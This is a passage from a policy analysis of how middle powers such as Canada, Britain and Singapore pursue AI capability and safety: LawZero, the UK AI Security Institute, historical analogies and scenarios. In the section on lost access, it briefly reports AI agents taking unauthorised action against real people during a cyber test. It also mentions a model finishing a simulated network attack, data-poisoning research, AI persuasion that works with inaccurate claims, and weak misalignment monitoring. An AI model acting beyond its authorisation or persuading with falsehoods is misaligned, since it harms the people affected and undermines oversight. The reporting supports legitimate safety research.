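LawZero described Nvidia's donation as essential to training and testing the core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The laboratory was therefore relying on support that an American company could stop providing, although Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praises LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity."

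The September funding makes this less serious. Hypertec and 5C had already announced a research hub with Mila (2025), the Montreal institute where Bengio started LawZero, as part of a campus costing up to C$250 million. Canadian companies would run the machines, and Washington could not easily switch them off. The chips will almost certainly still be American designs, so an embargo could stop LawZero from expanding. For now that would only delay research, because no hospital or power company depends on Scientist AI yet, but it would matter more if they came to rely on it.

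LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but it now depends on two governments, its largest known funders. Solomon expects AI built "on Canadian terms", while Bengio describes his aim as a global public good. These aims could conflict if, for example, Ottawa wanted a Canadian company to get the results first.

### Safety as a national speciality

A middle power that specialises in safety can succeed without beating its competitors. If an American company copied LawZero's method, LawZero would be close to its goal, whereas being copied would be a disaster for AMI Labs. Ramadori told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the staff would be opening champagne. The cost is also modest, at about 6% of the public money that Korea plans to put into its frontier project, and Germany is paying part of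 it.

Canada would gain little commercially if LawZero published a working method, because American and Chinese developers could use it too, and with more chips. Canada would not gain a chokepoint either. The main benefit would be that the AI systems Canadians already import would become less dangerous. Every other country would get the same benefit, including those that paid nothing, which is the usual reason governments spend too little on this kind of research.

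A trustworthy guardrail would also benefit Canada directly by making a downloaded Chinese model a better fallback. It could block harmful actions that come from hidden training, though it would do less about slanted answers. Canada would also have people who had worked on the method themselves. LawZero's guardrail resembles the separate shutdown equipment in CANDU reactors. Expertise in AI safety might carry over to foreign systems, as CANDU expertise did to an American reactor, even if no one ever builds a complete Scientist AI.

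The case against specialising in safety is that American laboratories also do safety research and have the strongest models to study. Canada could also pay for experts to test foreign models, as Britain does, without inventing a new kind of AI. LawZero's advantage is that it can pursue an idea that the American companies have commercial reasons to ignore. It may also attract people who are uneasy about working for them. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer (2026), Bengio called on staff who put safety first to leave frontier companies. LawZero cannot match their pay, but it has only 40 people, so a few dozen good recruits would change what it can do.

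Buyers are harder to find. Solomon has said that LawZero's system is meant to oversee the agents that frontier laboratories deploy worldwide, but no law obliges those laboratories to use it. Businesses may want it anyway. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and a guardrail that estimated the risk soundly might change their minds. Ottawa could help most by becoming the first customer, as Ontario Hydro was for CANDU, and requiring such a guardrail on the agents its own departments use.

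LawZero would also lose control of its work if it published everything. Canada could not enforce its conditions on India's reactor once India had it, and a published method would be even harder to take back. LawZero could instead publish its research and keep a trained Predictor under supervision, so that others could check the safety argument without receiving a finished system. But a hospital in another country would then depend on a laboratory in Montreal, and on the two governments that fund it, to keep its guardrail running.

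## The UK AI Security Institute and testing without a national model

Britain tests the strongest American AI models but has never built a frontier model of its own. In 2023 it considered paying for a national model but instead set up a public testing body, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute's record is the best evidence on whether a country needs its own frontier model to do serious safety research. It has done good research without one, but in 2026 it twice lost access to the models it wanted to study.

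### Why Britain decided against a national model

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted some sovereign capability in the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The budget helps explain why the taskforce decided against building a "BritGPT". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so £100 million might have paid for one model of that size, with little left for researchers or a successor.

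The American companies, however, were willing to let a friendly government examine their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how fast their systems were improving. Sunak recalled that the pace surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit, where several developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

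The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also gets priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other British researchers. South Korea plans to invest $3.5 billion in its frontier project, about forty times the institute's annual funding.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 outside projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund behind the grants has reached £27 million, including money from partners such as Anthropic, so a company that the institute tests also supports its grants.

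### Measuring persuasion and hacking

The institute needed no special access for the persuasion study it ran with Oxford University, which was first published in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

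The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them. A third experiment tested professional canvassers.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
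|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models seem to have won by making more claims. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

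In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years added 6.6 pence to the average gift, and the AI added 21.3 pence. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and a real campaign would struggle to hold a stranger's attention for 14 minutes.

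The researchers used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which any university can pay to use. A country with no AI industry could have run the same study if it had the staff and the money to pay thousands of participants.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release requires special access. In April 2026 the institute ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step network attack. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. But even one success was important for officials to know about, because no earlier model had finished.

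These tests are getting more expensive. An agent often gets further on a task when it can use more computing power, so a low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

The institute also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In 2026 it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Any government that plans to fall back on a downloaded model can use that figure, even without a testing body of its own.

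### Losing access in June and September 2026

The institute had already tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Washington ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreigners' access. Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say whether the institute still had access, but it almost certainly did not, because Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

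Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption, but Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that the lobbying had produced little. Britain got Fable 5 back when everyone else did, despite having tested American models for two and a half years.

The second loss affected the institute more directly. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first, which it had never done with a frontier model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Over the summer the institute had reported that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. Anthropic did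 not explain the exclusion, and there is no evidence that the report caused it, but a tester that relies on a company's goodwill has some reason to worry about publishing bad news.

Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to keep them from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw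 the models.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and reports that it also restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it, so Britain apparently needed Washington's consent to test DeepMind's models.

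*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the arrangement "patronage", which seems fair. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal counts somewhat against his view. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the AI Security Institute has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. The two institutions jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The United States therefore benefits from the relationship too, though it could replace British testers more easily than Britain could replace American models.

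A British frontier model would not have prevented either loss, because the institute would still have needed to test the American models that British people and their attackers use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 some private evaluators gained closer access to the American companies than any foreign government had. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, would have access much like its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. A month later OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to inspect how models work.

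| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
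| UK AI Security Institute | Many models before release, if the company and Washington allow it | It publishes many results, but the government does not say which models it is testing |

Ministers gave that last answer when an MP asked in January which companies had shared their newest models (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament also has trouble scrutinising the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

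METR had also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. In the review, published in October, METR tentatively agreed, mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A British official who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

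These arrangements help a middle power only through what the evaluators publish. METR has no duty to warn the British or South Korean government, and the companies set the terms. Britain could ask to place its own examiners inside the companies, but the June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, so British examiners would have lost access the same afternoon.

### What testing cannot reach

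A tester with access to a finished model can give it tasks and record what it does. That is often enough to find a dangerous ability, but it helps much less in learning how the model acquired that ability. The tester usually can't see the training data, the intermediate versions or the choices about what to reward. AI companies also use some models internally without releasing them, so a flawed model could do harm inside a company before any outside tester sees it.

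Open-weight models fill part of this gap. Researchers can examine their internal activity, train them further and repeat an experiment as often as they like, and no company can withdraw their copy. In October 2026 the institute used open-weight biological models to test whether developers can make such models safer by removing hazardous material from the training data. The method was effective and selective, but further training could weaken the protection.

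Some questions require researchers to train a model themselves. In 2025 the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, to study how much harmful training data it takes to corrupt a model. They trained many models of different sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found that attackers may need less harmful data than researchers had assumed. None of these models was near the frontier, so for this kind of research a country needs only the people and computers to train medium-sized models, which costs far less than competing with OpenAI.

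A fully open model such as Switzerland's Apertus also has public training data, and Britain can study the model without paying to develop its own.

Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Turing Institute, told the House of Lords in June that Britain could train a sovereign model for "millions of pounds, not billions", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. The minister promised only to look into it. At that price the model would be worth funding for research, especially if its builders published everything, because British scientists could choose what to change between training runs. But it would be of little use for studying the newest dangers, which appear first in the most capable models.

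Unlike Apertus or a smaller British model, a national frontier model would let public researchers watch a very large training run as it happened and stop it if something went wrong. They would still learn only about that model. The British government's investment in Ineffable Intelligence might provide some of this more cheaply, if the company let the institute observe its training from the start.

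### Singapore and Canada

Singapore has moved further from building models than one would have expected from its spending in 2023. Late that year it committed S$70 million to a programme for South-East Asian language models, centred on the SEA-LION family. Researchers trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Later versions adapt foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

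Meanwhile, Singapore built up its testing. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to check their own systems. In May 2024 it turned a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, started with S$50 million of public money, into its AI safety institute. In 2025 it helped lead an international exercise in which several countries' institutes tested AI agents together. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking.

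Singapore's most distinctive contribution has been diplomatic. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from the leading American companies and from Chinese universities, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Singapore has good relations with both superpowers, so it can hold such meetings more easily than a close American ally like Britain. Its record of testing unreleased American models is not comparable to Britain's, so it had less to lose when Washington restricted access.

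Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain spends. Much of the money goes to outside researchers, and the institute is a partner in Britain's alignment grants. If Canada pays half of the C$300 million promised to LawZero, it will have put three times as much into one untested method as into its own institute. A small testing body can learn a lot from its partners, but it can't check a developer's claims on its own.

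### The Manchester Compact

Testing has given Britain influence over how other governments evaluate AI. Its institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and has agreements with Australia and Germany. It also belongs to an international network of institutes that met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared methods, but none of these activities oblige companies to do anything.

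Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to turn this influence into an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Downing Street also published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November.

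Independent checks matter most to the institute because they could give it a claim to access that doesn't depend on goodwill. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president, as Butcher notes, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. An agreement acceptable to the United States might let American evaluators do all the checking.

Britain could instead act alone and require tests by law. When a peer proposed in June that the institute be able to delay or block a launch, the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

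Canada's nuclear regulator can review an American reactor because no one may build one in Canada without a licence. A British law could give a regulator similar power over GPT-6, because OpenAI wants to sell it in Britain. The law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic limited that model to vetted American organisations, so there were no British sales for a regulator to delay.

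## What the cases share and where AI differs

Nearly all the older projects had a domestic buyer before they had a finished product, while most of the AI projects still don't have one. The answers to the other four questions vary more.

| Case | Constraint removed | Dependence that remained | Cost and time | First buyers | Expertise and leverage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's CANDU reactors | American enrichment | Heavy water; no foreign help with faults | C$4.4 billion in federal research subsidies by 1997; 27 years to a large station | Ontario Hydro | Respected regulator; little hold over buyers |
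| Urenco's centrifuges | American enrichment | American customers, half of revenue | Shared by three states since 1970 | Utilities in the three countries | A quarter of world capacity |
| France's licensed reactors | Lack of a cheap large reactor | Westinghouse's licence, until 1981 | 58 reactors; heavy debt at EDF | EDF | Own designs, some exports |
| South Korea's licensed reactors | Lack of a reactor industry | Westinghouse's claim on the design | 31 years from first plant to first export order | KEPCO | Full design skill, restricted exports |
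| Airbus | American hold on airliners | Engines, American export rules | About $15 billion of launch aid, by the American count; 33 years to pass Boeing | Air France, Lufthansa | Control of its designs; market lead |
| Embraer | Lack of aircraft for small airfields | Engines, cockpit electronics | Bankrupt 25 years after its founding, then recovered | Brazil's air force | Control of its designs |
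| Ariane | American conditions on launches | Foreign customers to share the cost | Six years to first flight; now up to €340 million a year in support | European governments, Intelsat | Own access to space, with a gap in 2023–24 |
| Japan's rockets | American conditions on launches | American licence, until 1994 | 25 years to an all-Japanese large rocket | Japanese government | Own access to space, few foreign customers |
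| European laboratories | American models, if a new method works | American chips and cloud services | Over $1 billion each for AMI and Ineffable | None guaranteed | Researchers, who can leave |
| National language models | Foreign models, in part | American chips | $3.5 billion planned in South Korea | None guaranteed | Trained teams; open data in Switzerland |
| ASML | None | American parts and law | Over €6 billion; about 20 years | Intel, Samsung, TSMC | A monopoly the Dutch government cannot use freely |
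| New AI chips | Nvidia's chips for running models, in part | ASML's machines, American design software | $250 million in one funding round for Rebellions | Research institutes, a few companies | Chip designers |
| LawZero | The leaders' training method, if its design works | American chips, two governments' money | Up to C$300 million | None yet | About 40 staff, an untested design |
| UK AI Security Institute | Reliance on companies' own safety claims | Access that companies or Washington can withdraw | £66 million a year | British government | Over 100 technical staff |

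None of these projects made a country fully independent. The better ones left the country with a dependence it could manage, either because several suppliers competed for its business or because a break in supply would take years to cause harm. Copying under licence was usually faster than inventing, but it left a foreign company or government with a claim on the technology. France and Japan eventually freed themselves of these claims, but South Korea has not.

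### Five conditions

The older successes share five conditions, though not every project met all of them.

1. The path removed a constraint that was still there when the product was ready.
2. The leaders' product changed slowly, so a design that took fifteen years was still worth buying.
3. A buyer at home committed itself early and kept ordering.
4. Governments kept paying for decades, including years with few sales.
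5. The country could import whatever it chose not to make.

Eight older cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially as several tend to occur together. A state-owned utility, for example, is both a buyer and a source of long-term funding. The third condition probably has the best support. Airbus is a partial exception, because the order that rescued it came from an American airline, but government loans had funded it until then. EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, reviewed the reactor projects of the 1950s and 1960s and also concluded that new designs will probably need effective partnerships between government and industry.

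Having the best method is not among the things the cases share. Economists still argue about whether light-water reactors beat the alternatives on merit. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) attributes their success in the United States to government experiments and demonstration plants, in which they proved the most economical and reliable. Cowan credits the Navy's early choice, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees that the main causes lay outside the technology. Both accounts could be true, since light water already had a head start when the other designs were tested. The answer hardly mattered for Canada, because CANDU reactors gave Ontario half its electricity from Canadian fuel whether or not light water was the better design.

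### Sweden's reactor and Japan's computer

Successful programmes leave behind companies, customers and archives, so they are much easier to find than cancelled ones. Many failed programmes may also have met the conditions drawn only from successes. Sweden is a useful check because it began on almost the same path as Canada.

After the Second World War, Sweden wanted to remain neutral and produce its own energy. It planned reactors that would use heavy water and unenriched Swedish uranium, according to *Ågesta nuclear combined heat and power plant*, a history by the state power company Vattenfall. The reactors could also have made plutonium for a Swedish bomb. The first one, at Ågesta, supplied heat and electricity to a Stockholm suburb from 1964 to 1974, but it cost about 175 million kronor, compared with an estimate of 35 million.

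The second, at Marviken on the Baltic coast, had to compete with complete light-water plants that foreign companies were by then selling and that produced much cheaper electricity. In 1962 the developer, AB Atomenergi, therefore switched to a more ambitious design that would superheat steam inside the reactor. Vattenfall's *Marviken* puts the hoped-for saving at up to 20%. The new design needed enriched uranium, so the project gave up its original purpose to stay competitive.

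Vattenfall, the obvious customer, would take responsibility only for running the plant, and in 1968 it chose light water for its own first nuclear station. Tests at Marviken in 1969 found too much moisture in the steam, and new calculations showed that the reactor would be unstable under some conditions. The government cancelled it in May 1970. Engineers then added an oil-fired boiler, and Marviken became an oil-fired power station.

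Sweden, like Canada, had public money and a capable engineering industry. But the constraint that had pushed it toward its own reactor design disappeared, because light-water plants were cheap to buy and Sweden had no use for the plutonium once it accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also lost its home buyer, Vattenfall, which came to see Marviken as somebody else's project, whereas Ontario Hydro had helped design CANDU from the start.

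Britain, Italy and Japan also each built a prototype heavy-water reactor, but none of them led to a commercial fleet. Britain chose its design for its next power stations in 1974 and dropped it two years later. Of these five national programmes, only Canada's produced a fleet.

Some of the Swedish spending proved useful, because Asea, the main contractor at Marviken, used what it had learned to develop its own light-water reactors. Högselius's *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy in Sweden* reports that Swedish companies started up 12 large reactors between 1972 and 1985, nine of which Asea designed. Sweden therefore got its reactor industry by abandoning its own technical path at the right time.

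Japan's Fifth Generation project took a technical path within AI itself that was later abandoned. In 1982 the trade ministry set out to build computers that would reason by formal logic, with many processors working in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built working machines, but ordinary processors from American companies improved so quickly that they overtook the project's specialized ones, and few customers wanted the machines. Japan met the fourth condition, with ten years of steady funding, but failed the second.

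### How long an advantage lasts

The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Suppose a new method starts out A times as efficient as the leaders' method, and the leaders improve theirs by a factor of g each year. If the new method stands still, its advantage lasts

log A ÷ log g years.

A tenfold advantage lasts about 47 years over a technology that improves by 5% a year, but about two years over one that becomes three times as efficient every year. Both rates are illustrative, but AI is surely much closer to the second.

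The new method can also improve, but to keep its advantage, its developers must find improvements as fast as the leaders do, with far fewer chips for experiments. So a country whose method needs little compute at first will still need a lot later.

### The other conditions

American control over models and chips looks lasting, but a new training method would remove only control over models. The chip shortage could also end for unrelated reasons. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out that Nvidia's chips would matter less if running models became much cheaper, or if Huawei, Google and Amazon supplied enough alternatives. A country that had spent ten years avoiding Nvidia would then be in Sweden's position.

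Governments could create a domestic buyer for national AI models, but so far they mostly haven't. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), a study of how the AI market might develop, lists public procurement among the few policies that work in almost any future. But a ministry that commits to a national model has to use a weaker tool for some years, and its staff, unlike Ontario's electricity customers, can open a better one in a browser.

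Cost gives middle powers more reason for hope, because early experiments are cheaper in AI than they were in nuclear power. Nobody could judge a reactor design properly without building a reactor, but researchers can test a training method on small models and learn something within weeks. Five people wrote the *H-JEPA* paper. Germany can afford to start with ten teams and keep three, which no government could have done with full-sized power stations. The large costs come later, when a method works and has to be scaled up, and governments then have to keep paying for each new generation of models.

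AI looks worst on the freedom to import, because the best chips have far fewer suppliers than aircraft engines and one government controls most chip exports. Stockpiled chips, or Korean and Japanese chips for running models, would not replace a steady supply of chips for training.

### Leaders that can copy and automate

The older projects also had an unplanned advantage because the leaders were slow to adopt a rival's method. Westinghouse had factories, licences and customers for light-water reactors, and would have been unlikely to switch to heavy water even if CANDU had been cheaper. Boeing took seven years to follow Airbus into digital flight controls. A leading AI company can try a promising method in weeks, so if a European laboratory found one, a leading company could still scale it first.

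AI may also speed up its own development, which is one of Leicht's reasons for expecting followers to fall further behind. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow". That seems too strong, because followers can copy results instead of producing them, and experiments still take chips and time however many AI agents a company has.

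But automated research is a particular problem for anyone who wants to take a different path. The best reason to expect good ideas outside the leading companies is that researchers there are too busy with the current method to try alternatives. A company with thousands of research agents could assign some of them to neglected ideas, including every unusual method that a middle power publishes.

The analogy is strongest on people and ideas. If better methods matter as much as Kaplan thinks, a small group with the right one can achieve a great deal. Such groups can also move, as the wartime scientists did when they came to Montreal and as LeCun and Silver did when they left rich American companies. However, they or their staff may go back if they receive another offer.

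The conditions favour research on a different technical path but weigh against running a national industry based on it for decades. A government can find out cheaply whether an idea works, but if it does, building an industry on it will take chips, customers and a way to stay ahead of companies that have read the same papers.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Two of the conditions, how fast the target moves and how much it hurts to be cut off from the best models, depend on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and co-authors built four scenarios for middle powers from the same two variables. They call the second the frontier premium, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

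| Scenario | Frontier progress | Frontier premium | AI path that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Downloaded or modest national models, used widely |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | The same models, adopted quickly, with good testing and guardrails |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A new method, or a frontier project pooled among countries |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A supply that the leaders need, plus cheap research bets |

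Carnegie itself suggests the supply position for Chokepoint World. The other entries in the last column follow from the five conditions.

Tiered Access is the scenario most like the reactor and airliner cases. The best systems are far better than anything a country can download, so the constraint lasts, and they improve slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. A method that took eight years to mature would still find customers. In the other three scenarios, either the best systems improve too fast for a newcomer to catch up or a free model removes most of the reason to build a new one. Governments that justify a new path by pointing to CANDU or Airbus are in effect betting on Tiered Access.

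In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly by blocking distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). American security agencies then restrict the best models. Carnegie thinks the best bet for some middle powers is a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. AI Frontiers adds that an ally would have to be trustworthy, with well-defended data centres and strict control of model weights. Urenco's partners suffered a serious security breach in the 1970s through one careless subcontractor.

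In the two scenarios with a small premium, using AI well matters more than building it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that adapting frontier AI to government and the economy is the one race middle powers can still lead. If progress is fast, dangerous abilities also spread quickly through cheap models, which makes trustworthy guardrails more valuable.

### How large is the premium?

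Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that the premium on having the very best model is small. It accepts that some military uses need the best model, but says one near the frontier is enough for the great majority of work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Leicht disagrees in *Import Imperatives*, arguing that AI will make competition so tight that small differences decide it. High-frequency traders, for example, already pay for enormous infrastructure to save microseconds.

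Wired-Gov and Leicht may both be right, but about different customers. A hospital that writes its discharge letters with last year's model loses very little, while a bank that defends itself with last year's model could lose a lot if its attackers have this year's. Most firms are not high-frequency traders, so Wired-Gov's description probably fits more of the economy today, and Leicht's probably fits more of national security.

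The two variables are also connected. A follower that is always six months behind has a small capability gap to close when the frontier moves slowly and a large one when it moves fast. Winter-Levy and co-authors add that heavy spending on compute may produce both rapid progress and a bigger lead for the country that spends most. So Tiered Access, the best scenario for a different path, may be one of the less likely ones.

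The situation in late 2026 for models that anyone can use is closest to Transform or Die, because open-weight models trail them by only a few months. For models that companies share only with approved partners, it is closer to Chokepoint World.

Gahntz uses different variables, namely how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital a competitive one requires. Europe's best scenario is Specialized Frontiers, where general models are much alike but lasting leads appear in fields that depend on private data and close ties to an industry. Carnegie's two variables can hardly describe this outcome, because a country could be well behind the general frontier and still be ahead in controlling machine tools. World models trained on European factory recordings would be most valuable in this scenario. Suppliers of chips and computing benefit in all four of Gahntz's scenarios, which fits Carnegie's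 view that a chokepoint is useful in almost every future.

A government can compare the costs of wrong guesses, even though it cannot choose which scenario occurs. Germany would lose at most 125 million euros on its contest if no new method appeared. A coalition would make a much more expensive mistake if it spent $500 billion on a frontier project and then found good models free to download. Carnegie warns that waiting for certainty is also risky, citing Taiwan, which would be worse off today had it not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

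### What each path bought in bargaining

A supplier can demand at most the difference between what its product is worth to a customer and what the customer's next best option is worth. Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to a country and its fallback is worth 70. Washington could then attach conditions that reduce the value of access by up to 30 before the country would do better to refuse. If the fallback were worth 90, the limit would be 10, even if the country never switched to it.

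The main bargaining value of a national or downloaded model is that, if it is a credible alternative, a country can adopt American or Chinese systems and keep the ability to leave them. Abecassis and colleagues describe a country without such a model as choosing between dependency and weakness. If it adopts the foreign systems, their owners can restrict the service or impose bad terms, and if it avoids them, it falls behind economically and militarily. Chatham House rates foreign open-source models as significantly better than foreign closed ones for preserving the option to leave, but warns that a country using them can still be dependent.

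A supply that others need can bring more, but governments find it harder to use. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* recommends finding a sector that lies between AI progress and its real-world effects, and building economic and foreign policy around it. Forethought, a research group, suggests using America's need for allies against China to bargain for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology, but concedes that securing this access is the hard part.

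The record suggests that being a key supplier brings income and attention, but that threatening to cut off supply works poorly. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Urenco has benefited more from its position than the Dutch government has from ASML's, probably because Urenco never tried to use its position against Washington. It sells the United States something the country lacks and expands when asked.

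Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, proposes combining such strengths in small coalitions whose members need one another about equally. Liu's example is the optical components for advanced AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each specialise in a different part. This could work well commercially. But because one of the four companies is American, Washington could interrupt this supply chain as easily as ASML's, and the arrangement seems unlikely to deter it from doing so.

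Trusted expertise costs the least of the three. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges middle powers to found well-paid expert bodies for AI, as governments once did for nuclear energy and aerospace. Britain's institute gives the country early knowledge of American models and some influence over how others test them, at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier project. Expertise can earn a country access, but the host can withdraw it, as Britain found twice in 2026. Only a licensing law like the one behind Canada's nuclear regulator would make that access a right.

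### Does it help safety if more countries can build?

Some people who worry about AI think that a larger number of capable developers would make it more dangerous. A leader that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend months testing a model, but one that is only a few weeks ahead may feel it can't. Each additional developer also adds to the risk of an accident. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 6% with three developers and about 11% with six. Six developers would each have to halve their risk to bring the total back to 6%.

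Others think that if more countries can build AI, more can also check developers' claims, since officials who have never trained a model depend on what developers tell them. A world with only two or three developers also risks one of them gaining too much power. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota on a workshop held with the Canadian government, treats racing, control by a single actor and loss of control as separate dangers. This helps explain the disagreement, because a new developer probably makes racing worse and control by a single actor less likely, while its effect on loss of control depends on how well and how openly it works.

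The older cases support parts of both views. Japan's Fifth Generation project never came close to dominating computing, but it alarmed other governments. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. So a middle power can start a race it cannot win. India's test and Khan's theft show another risk, that people who acquire a skill for one purpose can use it for another. Open-weight models carry the same risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* supports them because they prevent power from concentrating, but says they require strong defences against misuse.

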